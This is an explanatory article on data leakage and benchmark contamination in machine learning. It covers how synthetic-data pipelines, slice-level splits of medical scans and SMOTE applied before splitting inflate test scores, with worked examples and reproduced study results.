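# How synthetic training data leaks test-set information into AI evaluations

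## Test sets, synthetic data, and the points where they can meet

Machine-learning developers divide their data before they train a model. They use most of the examples for training, where an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the known answers. They keep a smaller part, the test set or held-out set, out of training and use it only to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. Many projects also set aside a validation set for decisions such as when to stop training. This division is called the split. A benchmark is a test set, usually public, that many groups use to compare their models' scores.

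A test score estimates a model's success rate in much the same way that an opinion poll estimates public opinion. If the test items are a random sample of the cases that matter, and nothing about how the model was made depended on which cases were sampled, then the model is as likely to succeed on a test item as on any other case of that kind. The score differs from the true success rate only by chance, and that error shrinks as the test grows. Suppose, however, that 50 of the 200 scans in a medical test were also in the training data. A model that reads 70% of new scans correctly and has memorized the answers to all 50 old ones will score 77.5%. The extra 7.5 points are inflation, and they would disappear on equally hard scans that could not have been in the training data.

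Leakage occurs when information about a test set reaches a model's training by any route and biases its score. The idea is older than language models. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining*, defined it as the introduction of information about the target of prediction that should not legitimately be available. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, explain that leakage is harmful because the model learns relationships that would not appear in further data from the same source. They also count cases in which no item appears twice. For example, leakage can occur when one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, a long-standing mistake in medical imaging.

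Contamination is the form of leakage in which test items, or restatements of them, appear in the training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, separate exact duplicates from test items with altered wording or punctuation, and note that researchers disagree on whether the altered items should count. *DCR* (2025) distinguishes exposure to the test questions alone from exposure to the questions with their answers. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the word more broadly, for any leaked information that gives a signal about the correct label of even one test example. The narrower sense is more useful for synthetic data because it separates contamination from leaks that leave no recognisable test item, which cause much of the difficulty.

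### Data from a generator

Synthetic data are examples produced by a procedure, called a generator, rather than collected. A hospital with few records of a rare disease can use an interpolation rule to create more, taking values partway between those of two real patients. A radiology group can train an image model on its chest scans and use it to generate scans of people who do not exist. A company that builds a coding assistant can have a language model write programming exercises with solutions.

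In all of these cases, test information can reach the training data without anyone copying a test question into it. A generator's output depends on what went into the generator, and on the people who chose it and wrote its instructions. A typical pipeline has eight stages: choosing seeds, fitting or choosing a generator, prompting, sampling, filtering, mixing with real data, training, and choosing the best version. Nearly every stage has its own route by which test information can enter.

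### The pipeline, stage by stage

A seed is a real example, document or prompt from which a generator makes new examples. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that rewrite a large existing body of text and others that expand a small set of seeds. Self-Instruct, which expands seeds, began with 175 tasks and produced more than 52,000 instructions, or about 300 per seed. At that rate, a single test item among the seeds would lead to hundreds of new examples. A test item can end up among the seeds if someone draws them from the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, or collects them from the web. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) mentions a synthetic dataset for coding models whose makers took their seeds from GitHub, which also hosts many copies of HumanEval,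 a widely used benchmark of short Python problems.

The next stage is obtaining the generator. If a team trains its own image model on scans that include the test scans, the model's parameters will depend on the test set. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) describes how synthetic examples then tend to cluster where the real data were dense. A team can instead use an existing language model, but that model's pretraining, a first round of training on an enormous body of text, may have included public benchmarks. When one model's outputs serve as training data for another, the first is called the teacher and the second the student, and training the student to imitate the teacher is called distillation. Any test data the teacher absorbed can therefore influence the student.

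Prompts specify the topic, format and difficulty of the new examples, and often include worked examples to imitate. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), each prompt for grade-school mathematics gives the teacher, GPT-4o, five question-and-answer pairs from the seed dataset, along with one question that the student model selected. The test set comes from the same original collection as the seeds, so a clean evaluation depends on keeping the two separate. A test item mixed in with the seeds could be copied directly into a prompt. Someone who has read the benchmark can also introduce test information by writing prompts with its questions in mind.

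Sampling draws outputs from the generator with some randomness. The random numbers are unrelated to the test, but this is the stage when memorised material comes out. A language model that has memorised a test question may produce it, or a variant of it, even when the prompt is unrelated to the benchmark.

The next step is filtering. In the typical coding pipeline that Matton and colleagues outline, language models write both the solutions to a set of prompts and the unit tests (short programs that check whether code returns the right results), and only solutions that pass go into training. If the unit tests came from the benchmark, or if a quality filter favoured examples that look like benchmark items, the selection of examples would carry test information into the training data. Decontamination, which means searching the training data for test items or near copies and removing them, also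 usually happens at this step. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents Portuguese language models, describes searching their synthetic data for runs of consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in benchmark datasets.

Most developers mix synthetic examples with real ones. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, combine rephrased web pages with original web text, half and half by default. The real half may contain test items, so the mixture can be contaminated even if the generator is clean. Training on the mixture adds no further test information as long as the developers don't use the test set during training. If they use the test score to decide when to stop, the test set becomes a second validation set.

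In the last stage, developers choose which version to keep, usually from several models trained with different prompts, generators and mixtures. Niklaus and colleagues judge each configuration by its average score on 12 benchmarks. This is a normal way to compare recipes, but a benchmark that helped to pick the recipe no longer gives an unbiased score for the winner. Some versions do well on those particular questions partly by chance, so picking the highest scorer selects for luck as well as quality.

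Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on the resulting bias. The expected bias of the reported score is at most σ√(2I), where σ measures the chance variation in a single score and I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores. Mutual information measures how much the choice depended on the scores. If the developers fixed their choice in advance, I is zero and so is the bias. If they pick one of m versions, I is at most the natural logarithm of m. For 20 versions and a test of 500 questions marked right or wrong, the limit is about 5.5 percentage points. The actual bias is usually smaller, because the scores of versions tested on the same questions tend to be too high or too low together.

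Such choices can also affect later training data. Yang and colleagues envision systems in which a model's weak spots on evaluations determine the topics of the next round of synthetic examples. If those evaluations include the test set, test results from one round influence the synthetic data generated for the next.

### A condition for clean synthetic data

All the routes into the synthetic data itself fall under one condition. Let T stand for the test items with their answers, D for the training part of the data, and S for the synthetic data. The synthetic data are clean if

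I(S; T | D) = 0.

I again stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The semicolon separates the two things being compared, S and T, and the vertical bar means "given". The condition holds when someone who already has the whole training part, D, would learn nothing more about the test items, T, by reading the synthetic data, S. D is taken as given because synthetic data are supposed to reflect it. A generator may use everything in the training part, so the condition checks only whether any information came from the test items.

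The condition holds whenever the generator uses only D and random numbers U that are independent of the test set T. Then S = g(D, U), where g is the whole procedure of fitting, prompting, sampling and filtering. With D fixed, S can vary only through U. Since U is independent of T, S is too, and the mutual information between S and T is zero. This is true regardless of how complex g is or how many samples it produces.

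Fitting the generator on test items changes the formula to S = g(D, T, U), and the argument no longer holds. Interpolation is the clearest example. Patient A, aged 40, is in the training set, and patient B, aged 60, is in the test set. Interpolating between them before the data is split creates a record halfway between the two, with an age of 50. Anyone who has A's record and knows the rule can work out B's age. In an image model, the same kind of dependence is spread over millions of parameters, so nobody could recover a test scan by arithmetic, but different test scans would have led to a different model and different outputs.

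Using an existing language model as the generator adds another input, its pretraining text. The condition still holds if that text has no connection with the test items beyond what D already contains, as when the test's authors wrote new questions after pretraining ended and kept them private. This is hard to establish for a public benchmark. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026), a study of privacy in synthetic data, also notes that when the generator is a large pretrained model and the source data are public, it is difficult to guarantee that the held-out part of the data was absent from pretraining.

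The condition covers only what the synthetic data add, so D needs its own check. The information that D and S together carry about the test is I(D; T) + I(S; T | D). If D already contained every test item, the second term would be zero, but the score would be worthless. A second term above zero also does not prove that the score is inflated. Strictly speaking, decontamination itself breaks the condition, because the filter uses the test set and the gaps it leaves depend on the test items, yet no one would expect those gaps to raise a score. The amount of information matters too, since choosing one of 16 prompts by test score can pass at most four bits into the synthetic data (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), while a copied test question with its solution can carry hundreds.

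Rewording a test question reduces the amount of test-set information it carries. For example, a language model might turn a question about a baker who sells 12 rolls at 40 cents each into one about a florist who sells a dozen roses at the same price. The baker and the original phrasing are gone, but the multiplication and its answer, $4.80, remain, so a student model that trains on the new question practises the same calculation. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, guarantees that a step with no fresh access to the test cannot increase the information about it, but does not guarantee that the step removes all of it. No information would remain only if the rewritten question had the same probability distribution whatever the original was, which would mean the rewriter was ignoring its input.

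Looking for copies therefore cannot settle whether the condition holds. *Position* (2026), a paper on privacy, argues that synthetic data can pass similarity checks and still depend on the source records in ways that an attacker can exploit. Conversely, synthetic data can match real records that the generator never received, simply because a good generator produces realistic data. *Phantoms and Disclosures* calls these matches "phantom disclosures". Both points apply to test items as well as to patients' records. Whether the condition holds depends on how the synthetic data were produced, and their appearance is only evidence of that.

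### Item leakage and distribution leakage

Suppose a developer knows that a benchmark consists of four-option questions on school biology, each a sentence or two long, and asks a language model to write ten thousand such questions. A student model trained on them will have practised the test's format, common topics and level of difficulty, even though the developer used no particular test question. This is distribution leakage, in which information about what is typical of a test leaks without any particular item. Item leakage is the leakage of information about particular test items, and contamination is its most direct form.

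Recent slang makes nearly the same distinction. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for test examples that enter training and "benchmaxxing" for optimising toward a benchmark without training on its test examples, for example by synthesising similar questions or tuning to the answer format. Niklaus and colleagues similarly distinguish the general quality of training data from "benchmark-format alignment".

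The condition I(S; T | D) = 0 covers only item leakage. Mutual information depends on an assumed distribution of test items, and the natural assumption here is that the test's recipe (its templates, topics, format and difficulty) is fixed and known, and only the particular items are random. Knowing the recipe then adds zero bits, so the ten thousand biology questions satisfy the condition, provided the developer worked from a description of the test and not from its questions. If the recipe were treated as unknown, almost any outside material on the subject would carry some information about the test, and the condition would rule out ordinary textbooks. In practice, the recipe and the items tend to leak together, because people usually learn a benchmark's recipe by reading its items.

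New questions can distinguish item leakage from distribution leakage. A gain from item leakage disappears on new questions written the same way as the originals. A gain from distribution leakage persists on those questions and shrinks only when the questions change form or topic while staying equally hard. Whether that gain is illegitimate depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

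## What medical imaging learned from leaking splits

Medical imaging has a long documented history of leakage, most of it involving real scans rather than synthetic ones. A scanner takes many images of each patient, so a developer who splits the images at random puts the same patients in both the training set and the test set. Several research groups have trained the same networks with and without this mistake and directly measured how much it inflates test scores for a range of diseases and types of scan.

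### Why one patient's slices are near copies

An MRI scan is a three-dimensional block of measurements. Developers often cut it into flat slices because networks that take flat images need less computing power and each patient then supplies many training examples. Neighbouring slices of a brain scan are often only about a millimetre apart, so a structure a few centimetres across appears in dozens of them with nearly the same outline. The slices also share the scanner's settings and the position of the patient's head. The spacing is finer in optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the retina and other tissue. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) shows consecutive OCT images of breast tissue, about 18 micrometres apart, that look alike in both their noise and their visible structures.

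A random split by image almost never keeps such slices together. Suppose that each patient has 13 slices and that each slice has an 80% chance of going into the training set and a 20% chance of going into the test set. Take any slice that landed in the test set. Its patient is new to the model only if the other 12 slices landed there too, which has a probability of

0.2¹² ≈ 0.000000004,

or about 4 in a billion. On average, 9.6 of the other 12 slices are in the training set. The chance that at least one of the two slices directly next to it is there is 96%.

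Every slice from a patient usually carries the same diagnosis, so a network that has learned to recognise the patient can give the right answer without recognising the disease. Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, tested for this with heart MRI from 45 people in four groups, three with heart disease and one healthy. When they drew the test images at random from everyone's scans, the network put 2.06% of them in the wrong group. When they held out all the images of one person from each group, the error rate was 46.80%, though this figure is rough because it rests on four people. A more telling experiment used the random split again but had the network identify which of the 45 people each image came from. The error rate was 1.53%, lower than for the four groups, even though there were 45 possible answers.

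### Brain scans with and without shared patients

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough comparison for brain scans in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. Hon and Khan had previously reported 96.25% accuracy in telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, but their code split the data by slice. Yagis and colleagues used scans of the same 200 people from OASIS, a public collection, to train and test two similar networks. The networks scored 94% and 97% with a slice-level split, but both scored 66% with a subject-level split, which puts all of a person's slices on the same side.

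They then extended the comparison to three networks (two variants of VGG16 and one ResNet-18, both standard image classifiers) and four sources of data. The Alzheimer's scans came from OASIS and a second public collection, ADNI. The Parkinson's scans came from the public PPMI collection and from a hospital in Versilia, Italy. Each dataset had equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so guessing would score 50%. For each person, they kept the eight slices with the most varied brightness values. They used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. The table gives the range of test accuracies across the three networks.

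| Data | People | Subject-level split | Slice-level split | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% | 28–31 |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% | 25–29 |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% | 46–48 |
| OASIS subsets, Alzheimer's | 34 | 54–57% | 99% | 41–45 |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% | 41–55 |
| OASIS, random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% | 43–46 |

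The paper reports that the slice-level split raised accuracy by 30 points on OASIS, 29 on ADNI, 48 on PPMI and 55 on Versilia. The gains were largest for Parkinson's, where the networks scored above 92% with the slice-level split but did no better than guessing on new people, so they had learned nothing usable about the disease. When the OASIS dataset was cut from 200 people to 34, accuracy on new people fell by about 12 points, as one would expect, while the slice-level score rose or stayed the same. A researcher who looked only at the slice-level score would have concluded that the smaller dataset was at least as good.

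The last row is a random-label test, in which Yagis and colleagues gave each person in OASIS a random diagnosis and attached it to all of that person's slices. The scans then contained no information about the labels, so the correct score for any model was 50%. The networks scored about 50% with the subject-level split but about 95% with the slice-level split. With the slice-level split, they could memorise each person's diagnosis and then recognise the same people in the test set.

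Several of the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this overfitting might have raised the scores on new people and narrowed the gaps in the other rows. This objection doesn't apply to the test with random labels, because no improvement in training could raise the score on new people above 50%, so the whole excess over 50% is inflation.

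Wen and colleagues had reached a similar result with Alzheimer's disease in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019), using ADNI scans from 336 patients and 330 healthy people. Yagis and colleagues report that balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) was 79% with a subject-level split and 100% with a slice-level split. Wen and colleagues also reviewed the published papers and judged that more than half might have suffered from leakage. Several of those with clear leakage had reported accuracies of 96% to 99%.

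Keeping each scan whole does not solve the problem if people were scanned more than once. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, trained networks on whole three-dimensional scans from repeat visits to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and normal ageing. Accuracy was 97% when different visits by the same person could fall on both sides of the split and 67% when they could not. Rumala then tested both sets of models on 26 further people. The models that had scored 97% got 39% right, and the others got 42%. That difference is well within chance, and guessing would have scored 33%. Separating people removes one source of error, but as the drop from 67% to 42% shows, it does not by itself make a small study accurate.

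### Tissue slides and retinal scans

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue on glass slides. A digitised slide can be tens of thousands of pixels wide, so developers cut it into small tiles. Splitting the data by tile puts tiles from each patient in both the training and test sets. *AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola, Maggio and colleagues, 2019) compared tile-level and patient-level splits on four tasks. The gap was largest on BreaKHis, a collection of breast tumour images that more than 40 papers had used. One classifier that sorted the tumours into eight types scored 94.0% with the tile-level split and 64.4% with the patient-level split.

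Their abstract gives the inflation as "up to 41%", and later papers repeat the figure, sometimes as 41 percentage points. It appears to be a relative change in the Matthews correlation coefficient rather than in accuracy. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. In cross-validation on the eight tumour types, it was 0.945 when training and test data shared patients and 0.561 when they did not, a fall of 41%. The largest gap in test accuracy was 34 percentage points.

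The gap was much smaller on some tasks. It was about 7 points for telling benign from malignant tumours in the same collection, and about 6 for identifying heart failure from heart tissue. On a set of healthy tissue from 11 organs there was almost no gap, since the classifiers scored above 99% with either split. A liver tile looks so unlike a lung tile that recognising the patient adds nothing. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on tasks where classifiers do poorly without it.

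Tampu and colleagues found the same pattern in OCT. They used one network throughout, and splitting by image instead of by patient or scan raised its measured accuracy by roughly 5 to 30 points. The gain was smallest for telling cancerous from healthy breast tissue, where accuracy was already 93.5% with a proper split. It was largest for a retinal dataset, where accuracy was 60.3% with a proper split and 89.9% without one.

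Their third dataset, Kermany's collection of retinal scans, had more than 14,500 downloads and came already divided into training and test sets. In its second version, 92% of the test set overlapped with the training set, so researchers who used the official split as provided got inflated scores. The network scored 91.1% on that split, 77.0% when Tampu and colleagues divided the images at random, and 66.9% when they kept each patient's images in a single set. The third version removed the overlap, and the network scored 70.4% on its official split.

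Both groups also used random labels to test for leakage, with weaker results than in the brain scans. Bussola and colleagues found a Matthews coefficient of 0.354 for benign and malignant tumours with the tile-level split, against about zero with the patient-level one. Tampu and colleagues' result was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), even with the official split, which had 92% overlap. A high score on random labels is strong evidence of leakage, but a low score does not rule it out, because a network may not memorise well enough to show the effect.

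### How far the mistake spread

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a rush of models for reading chest scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 and found 2,212, of which 61 were good enough to review in detail. None of the models in those 61 papers was of potential clinical use, because of flaws in method, underlying biases or both. Leakage was only part of the problem, and a recurring cause of it was public datasets that contained duplicates or were assembled from other public datasets, which makes it easy to train and test on the same image without knowing it.

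Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews of this kind from across the sciences and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. An earlier version of their survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gave a total of 329 and listed each review. The affected papers include 53 of the 100 in a neuropsychiatry review, 21 of the 24 in a medical review and all 17 in a satellite imaging review. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

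These totals count errors found by reviewers who went looking for them, often in fields where they already suspected problems. They leave out papers in fields that nobody has reviewed, so they can't be used to estimate how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan's case study shows why leakage can last. They re-examined studies that predicted civil wars, in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors, and a reader could not have found any of those errors from the papers alone.

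### A leaking benchmark whose score did not move

Removing leaked images does not always lower scores, however, even on a badly contaminated benchmark. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found one such case in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. They audited three public collections of brain MRI that researchers use to train tumour classifiers. Published accuracies above 98% are routine on these collections. The most widely used, the Nickparvar collection, combines images from three older sources. One of those sources, SARTAJ, is itself a popular benchmark.

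Vangala and colleagues looked for three kinds of leakage: duplicate images, shared patients, and a link between an image's source and its label. The usual tool for finding duplicates is a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. On a set of chest X-rays in which other checks had found no duplicates, a common version of the hash flagged 93% of the test images. The hash records only coarse changes in brightness, which are much the same in all chest X-rays taken from the same angle.

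They replaced the hash with a direct comparison of pixels. They shrank each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, subtracted the average brightness and scaled the resulting 4,096 numbers so that their squares summed to one. For two images x and y, the similarity is then the correlation

ρ(x, y) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₄₀₉₆y₄₀₉₆,

which equals 1 if the images differ only in overall brightness and contrast. They counted a test image as a duplicate if its correlation with any training image was at least 0.98. The chest X-rays produced no matches. In the Nickparvar collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-twin in the training set. Raising the threshold to 0.995 still left 432, which suggests that these were real duplicates and not just similar-looking brains. In SARTAJ, 22.3% of the test images were identical to a training image down to the last byte.

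The overlap between collections is even larger. About 83% of SARTAJ is also in the Nickparvar collection, so a researcher who trains on Nickparvar and uses SARTAJ for "external validation" is mostly testing on the training data.

To check for shared patients, Vangala and colleagues traced images back to an older release that still had patient codes. It contained 3,064 slices from 233 patients, an average of 13.2 per patient. They could trace 201 of the Nickparvar test images, and 192 of those (95.5%) came from a patient who also appeared in the training set. The other test images have no patient codes, so the rate among them is unknown.

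The third layer comes from differences between image sources, not from shared images or patients. The images without tumours came from a different source than most of the images with tumours, and files from different sources have different sizes and compression settings. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple classifier on such file properties alone, and it separated tumour from non-tumour images with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Two standard networks that used the images themselves, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, scored 0.965 and 0.967, and the best of the nine networks in the study scored 0.989. On the official test set of chest X-rays, the same file-based method scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

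The result shows that knowing a scan's source is nearly enough to know the answer. It does not prove that the networks used the source to make their predictions, because they never received the file properties. However, sources also leave traces in the pixels, such as differences in brightness, framing and resizing. In the previous section's terms, this is closer to distribution leakage than to item leakage, because the score would probably stay high on new scans from the same mixture of sources. A fairer test would use scans with and without tumours from the same hospitals and scanners.

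Vangala and colleagues then trained nine networks on the official training set, this time to distinguish three tumour types and no tumour. They scored each network on the test set with and without the 460 duplicates. Removing the duplicates raised balanced accuracy by 0.009 on average. The best network scored 0.950 both times.

This does not vindicate the benchmark, because most of the remaining test images probably leak as well. Let *a* be a network's accuracy on duplicates of training images, *b* its accuracy on other images of patients in the training set, and *c* its accuracy on new patients. If nearly all the remaining images belong to patients in the training set, as the traceable ones do, then approximately

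official score = 0.29*a* + 0.71*b*

score without duplicates = *b*

and the difference between them is 0.29(*a* − *b*). A difference near zero means that the networks did about as well on duplicates as on other slices of familiar patients. It carries no information about *c*, the accuracy that matters to a hospital.

Yagis and colleagues instead measured the gap between *b* and *c*. They changed the split and retrained the networks, so that in one condition the training data included no images from the test patients. Vangala and colleagues trained only on the official training set and changed which images they counted in the score. The two studies are therefore compatible, and a patient-level split of the Nickparvar images might still reveal a large drop.

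Vangala and colleagues offer other explanations for the stable score. The duplicates may be harder than the other images, which would hide any benefit from having seen them before. The networks may also have memorised little, since training was short and varied each image at random. To separate these possibilities, the researchers tested two models that had not trained on the collections, one built for biomedical images and one general-purpose. The duplicates were easier than the other images for the biomedical model but harder for the general-purpose one, so the test did not settle the question.

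They also tested the networks on SARTAJ after removing every image that matched the Nickparvar collection, and the average score fell by only 0.030. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the matching removed copies of images but not other slices of the same patients, and SARTAJ has known labelling errors for one type of tumour.

### Smaller effects in newer studies

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of having the same patients in the training and test sets, and found a difference of a few points at most. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of the retina, one from each eye. A common way of splitting this dataset treats a patient's two eyes as unrelated, so when 70% of the images are used for training, there is about a 70% chance that a test eye's partner is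 in the training set.

Ullah and colleagues set up the comparison so that only this exposure differed. For 362 of the 500 test patients, they moved the left-eye image into the training set, replacing other left-eye images to keep the set the same size, and kept the right-eye image for testing. They then compared the resulting model with one that had seen neither eye, using the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, averaged over eight diagnostic categories. The exposed model scored 1.2 points higher on the 362 right eyes but 0.4 points lower on patients who were new to both models, so its advantage came from having seen the other eye. The advantage appeared in all three repetitions, but it was not statistically significant in the one they tested.

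A small effect makes sense here because each patient contributes one other image instead of a dozen, and two eyes are less alike than two neighbouring slices. Recognising the patient is also a less reliable way to guess the answer, since on average across the diseases, 44% of affected patients had the disease in only one eye. A labelling mistake had a larger effect in this dataset than the split did. Many earlier studies had copied each patient's diagnoses to both eyes, which lowered the AUC by 2.7 points compared with using the correct label for each eye.

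Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, studied microscope images of single blood cells for signs of leukaemia. The dataset has 10,661 training images from 73 people, or nearly 150 each. Splitting by image instead of by person raised the AUC by 0.039 for two simple classifiers, from about 0.88 to 0.92. Both classifiers used fixed image features from a pretrained network. Albzour expects a larger effect in networks that can adjust those features to individual patients, but did not test this.

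Published results on the same dataset range much more widely. One earlier paper that split the data randomly by image reported 97.9% accuracy, while Albzour's best network averaged 81.8% on 28 new people. Leakage may not account for the whole 16-point gap, because the models and test images also differed. Two earlier studies used the dataset's official test set, which shares no people with the training set, and reported F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.88 to 0.90. Albzour's network scored 0.87, so the studies without shared patients roughly agree.

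Training and test sets can share hospital-specific features even when they have no patients in common. DeGrave and colleagues showed that models for detecting COVID-19 had learned markers specific to each hospital instead of signs of disease in the lungs. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar problem in pathology, where current models still carry a recognisable trace of the institution that supplied the tissue. It also reports shared patients and institutions in newer benchmarks that pair slides with text. A leaked case in these benchmarks comes with a full training record, including language drawn from the patient's report, rather than the single label used in older datasets. A model can then answer a question about a slide by recalling the report, and its score will look the same as if it had read the image.

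## Generators fitted before the data are split

If a developer fits a generator on a whole dataset before splitting the data, synthetic examples in the training set can carry information about test patients, as the 50-year-old halfway between patients A and B did. This can inflate the score even if the two sets have no real patient in common.

### Interpolating towards a test patient

The leak is easiest to trace in SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), an interpolation rule from 2002. Developers use it when one class is much rarer than the other, because a model trained on such data can score well by nearly always predicting the common class. SMOTE evens out the numbers by adding synthetic examples of the rare class, each computed as

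new = x + r(neighbour − x).

Here x is a real example of the rare class, written as a list of numbers; neighbour is one of the closest other examples of that class; and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The new example lies on the straight line between the two real ones and gets the same label.

Suppose each patient has a single measurement. A test patient with the rare disease is at 0. The nearest other patient with the disease is at 1 and the nearest healthy patient is at 0.5, both in the training set. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new case the label of the closest training example, so it wrongly labels the test patient healthy.

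Now suppose the developer ran SMOTE before splitting the data, starting from the test patient and using r = 0.3. The synthetic patient is at 0 + 0.3(1 − 0) = 0.3, has the disease label, and goes into the training set. It is the closest training example to the test patient, so the classifier gives the right answer. That answer came from the test patient's own position and label, and the classifier is no better at diagnosing anyone else at 0.

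Any r below 0.5 would also have corrected the error, so one synthetic patient has a 50% chance of doing so. Balancing a dataset often takes several synthetic patients per real one. If SMOTE generates six, each with r drawn at random between 0 and 1, and all six go into the training set, the chance that at least one has an r below 0.5 is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%.

Splitting the data after generating synthetic examples also puts some of those examples in the test set. They often lie between two real examples in the training set, which makes them easy to classify. The test set also becomes balanced, so the score no longer reflects how rare the condition is.

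Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured the combined effect on data with no pattern to learn. They generated 10,000 points with five random coordinates each and labelled a random 10% of them positive. Without SMOTE, a classifier had an AUC of 0.49, about the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUC was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.95 when they applied it before.

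### Near-perfect predictions of preterm birth

Vandewiele and colleagues ran this test because they doubted the many studies that had reported almost perfect predictions of preterm birth, meaning birth before 37 weeks. Doctors still find it hard to predict. The studies used a public database, released in 2008, of 300 recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus. Each recording came from a different pregnancy, and 38 of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth.

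The researchers found 24 machine-learning studies with clear results on the database. Eleven appeared to have oversampled (added synthetic examples of the rare class) before splitting the data. Eight others evaluated their models on only a subset of the recordings, and two cut the recordings into segments, which risks the same error as splitting brain scans by slice. Only three seemed to use a sound method.

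Vandewiele and colleagues then rebuilt all eleven suspect studies, using the same types of classifier and oversampling, and measurements as similar as possible. Where a paper left out a detail, they chose whatever gave the best result. When they oversampled before splitting the data, they came close to the published scores. The seven studies that had reported an AUC between 0.89 and 0.99 reached 0.92 to 0.99 in the reproduction. When they oversampled after the split, the AUC for all eleven fell to between 0.47 and 0.62.

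The table shows the six studies that reported an AUC for the whole database. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that adds more examples where the rare class is hard to separate from the common one.

| Classifier and oversampling method | Published AUC | Reproduced, oversampling before split | Reproduced, oversampling after split | No oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
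| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The reproductions matched the published scores when oversampling came before the data were split, so poor copying cannot explain the drop. The evidence about what the original researchers did is still indirect, because it rests on their descriptions and on this match.

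The recordings also make the published scores implausible. Vandewiele and colleagues tested several thousand measurements one at a time, and the best had an AUC of 0.69. Even that figure is inflated, because it is the best of thousands on the same small set of recordings. A combination of measurements could do better than any single one, but the reproduced models combined many and did not get near 0.9.

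Oversampling after the split raised the AUC in all eleven reproductions, but only by 2 to 11 points. Trying 19 oversampling methods and tuning their settings brought the best result to 0.65. Kovács, a co-author, had earlier found average gains of 4% to 10% on 104 other imbalanced datasets of similar size, whereas some of the published studies had reported gains of 40% to 50% from oversampling.

### Synthetic points or the order of steps

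Developers can handle a rare class without creating examples by using class weighting, which makes the training algorithm count each mistake on that class more heavily. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, used this alternative to find out which part of the faulty procedure causes the problem. The task was to predict which customers would leave a fictional telephone company, using data on 7,043 customers, 26.5% of whom left. Roy trained ten types of classifier on 15 random splits.

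| Order of steps | Method for the rare class | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing before the split | SMOTE | 84.0% | 0.839 |
| Processing before the split | Class weighting | 76.7% | 0.572 |
| Split first | SMOTE | 76.8% | 0.579 |
| Split first | Class weighting | 76.6% | 0.570 |

Running SMOTE before the split raised F1 by 26 points. When class weighting replaced SMOTE, preprocessing before the split made almost no difference. Roy's headline figure of 13.1 points is the average of the two results, so it understates the effect of SMOTE by half. In the class-weighting version, the only step done before the split was scaling, which puts all measurements on a common range using averages from the whole dataset. Those averages carry too little information about any one customer to noticeably affect the scores.

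Roy also found that 36.6% of the synthetic training examples had at least one real "parent" in the test set. This is close to the 36% expected by chance, since each synthetic example has two parents and each parent has an 80% chance of going into the training set (1 − 0.8² = 0.36).

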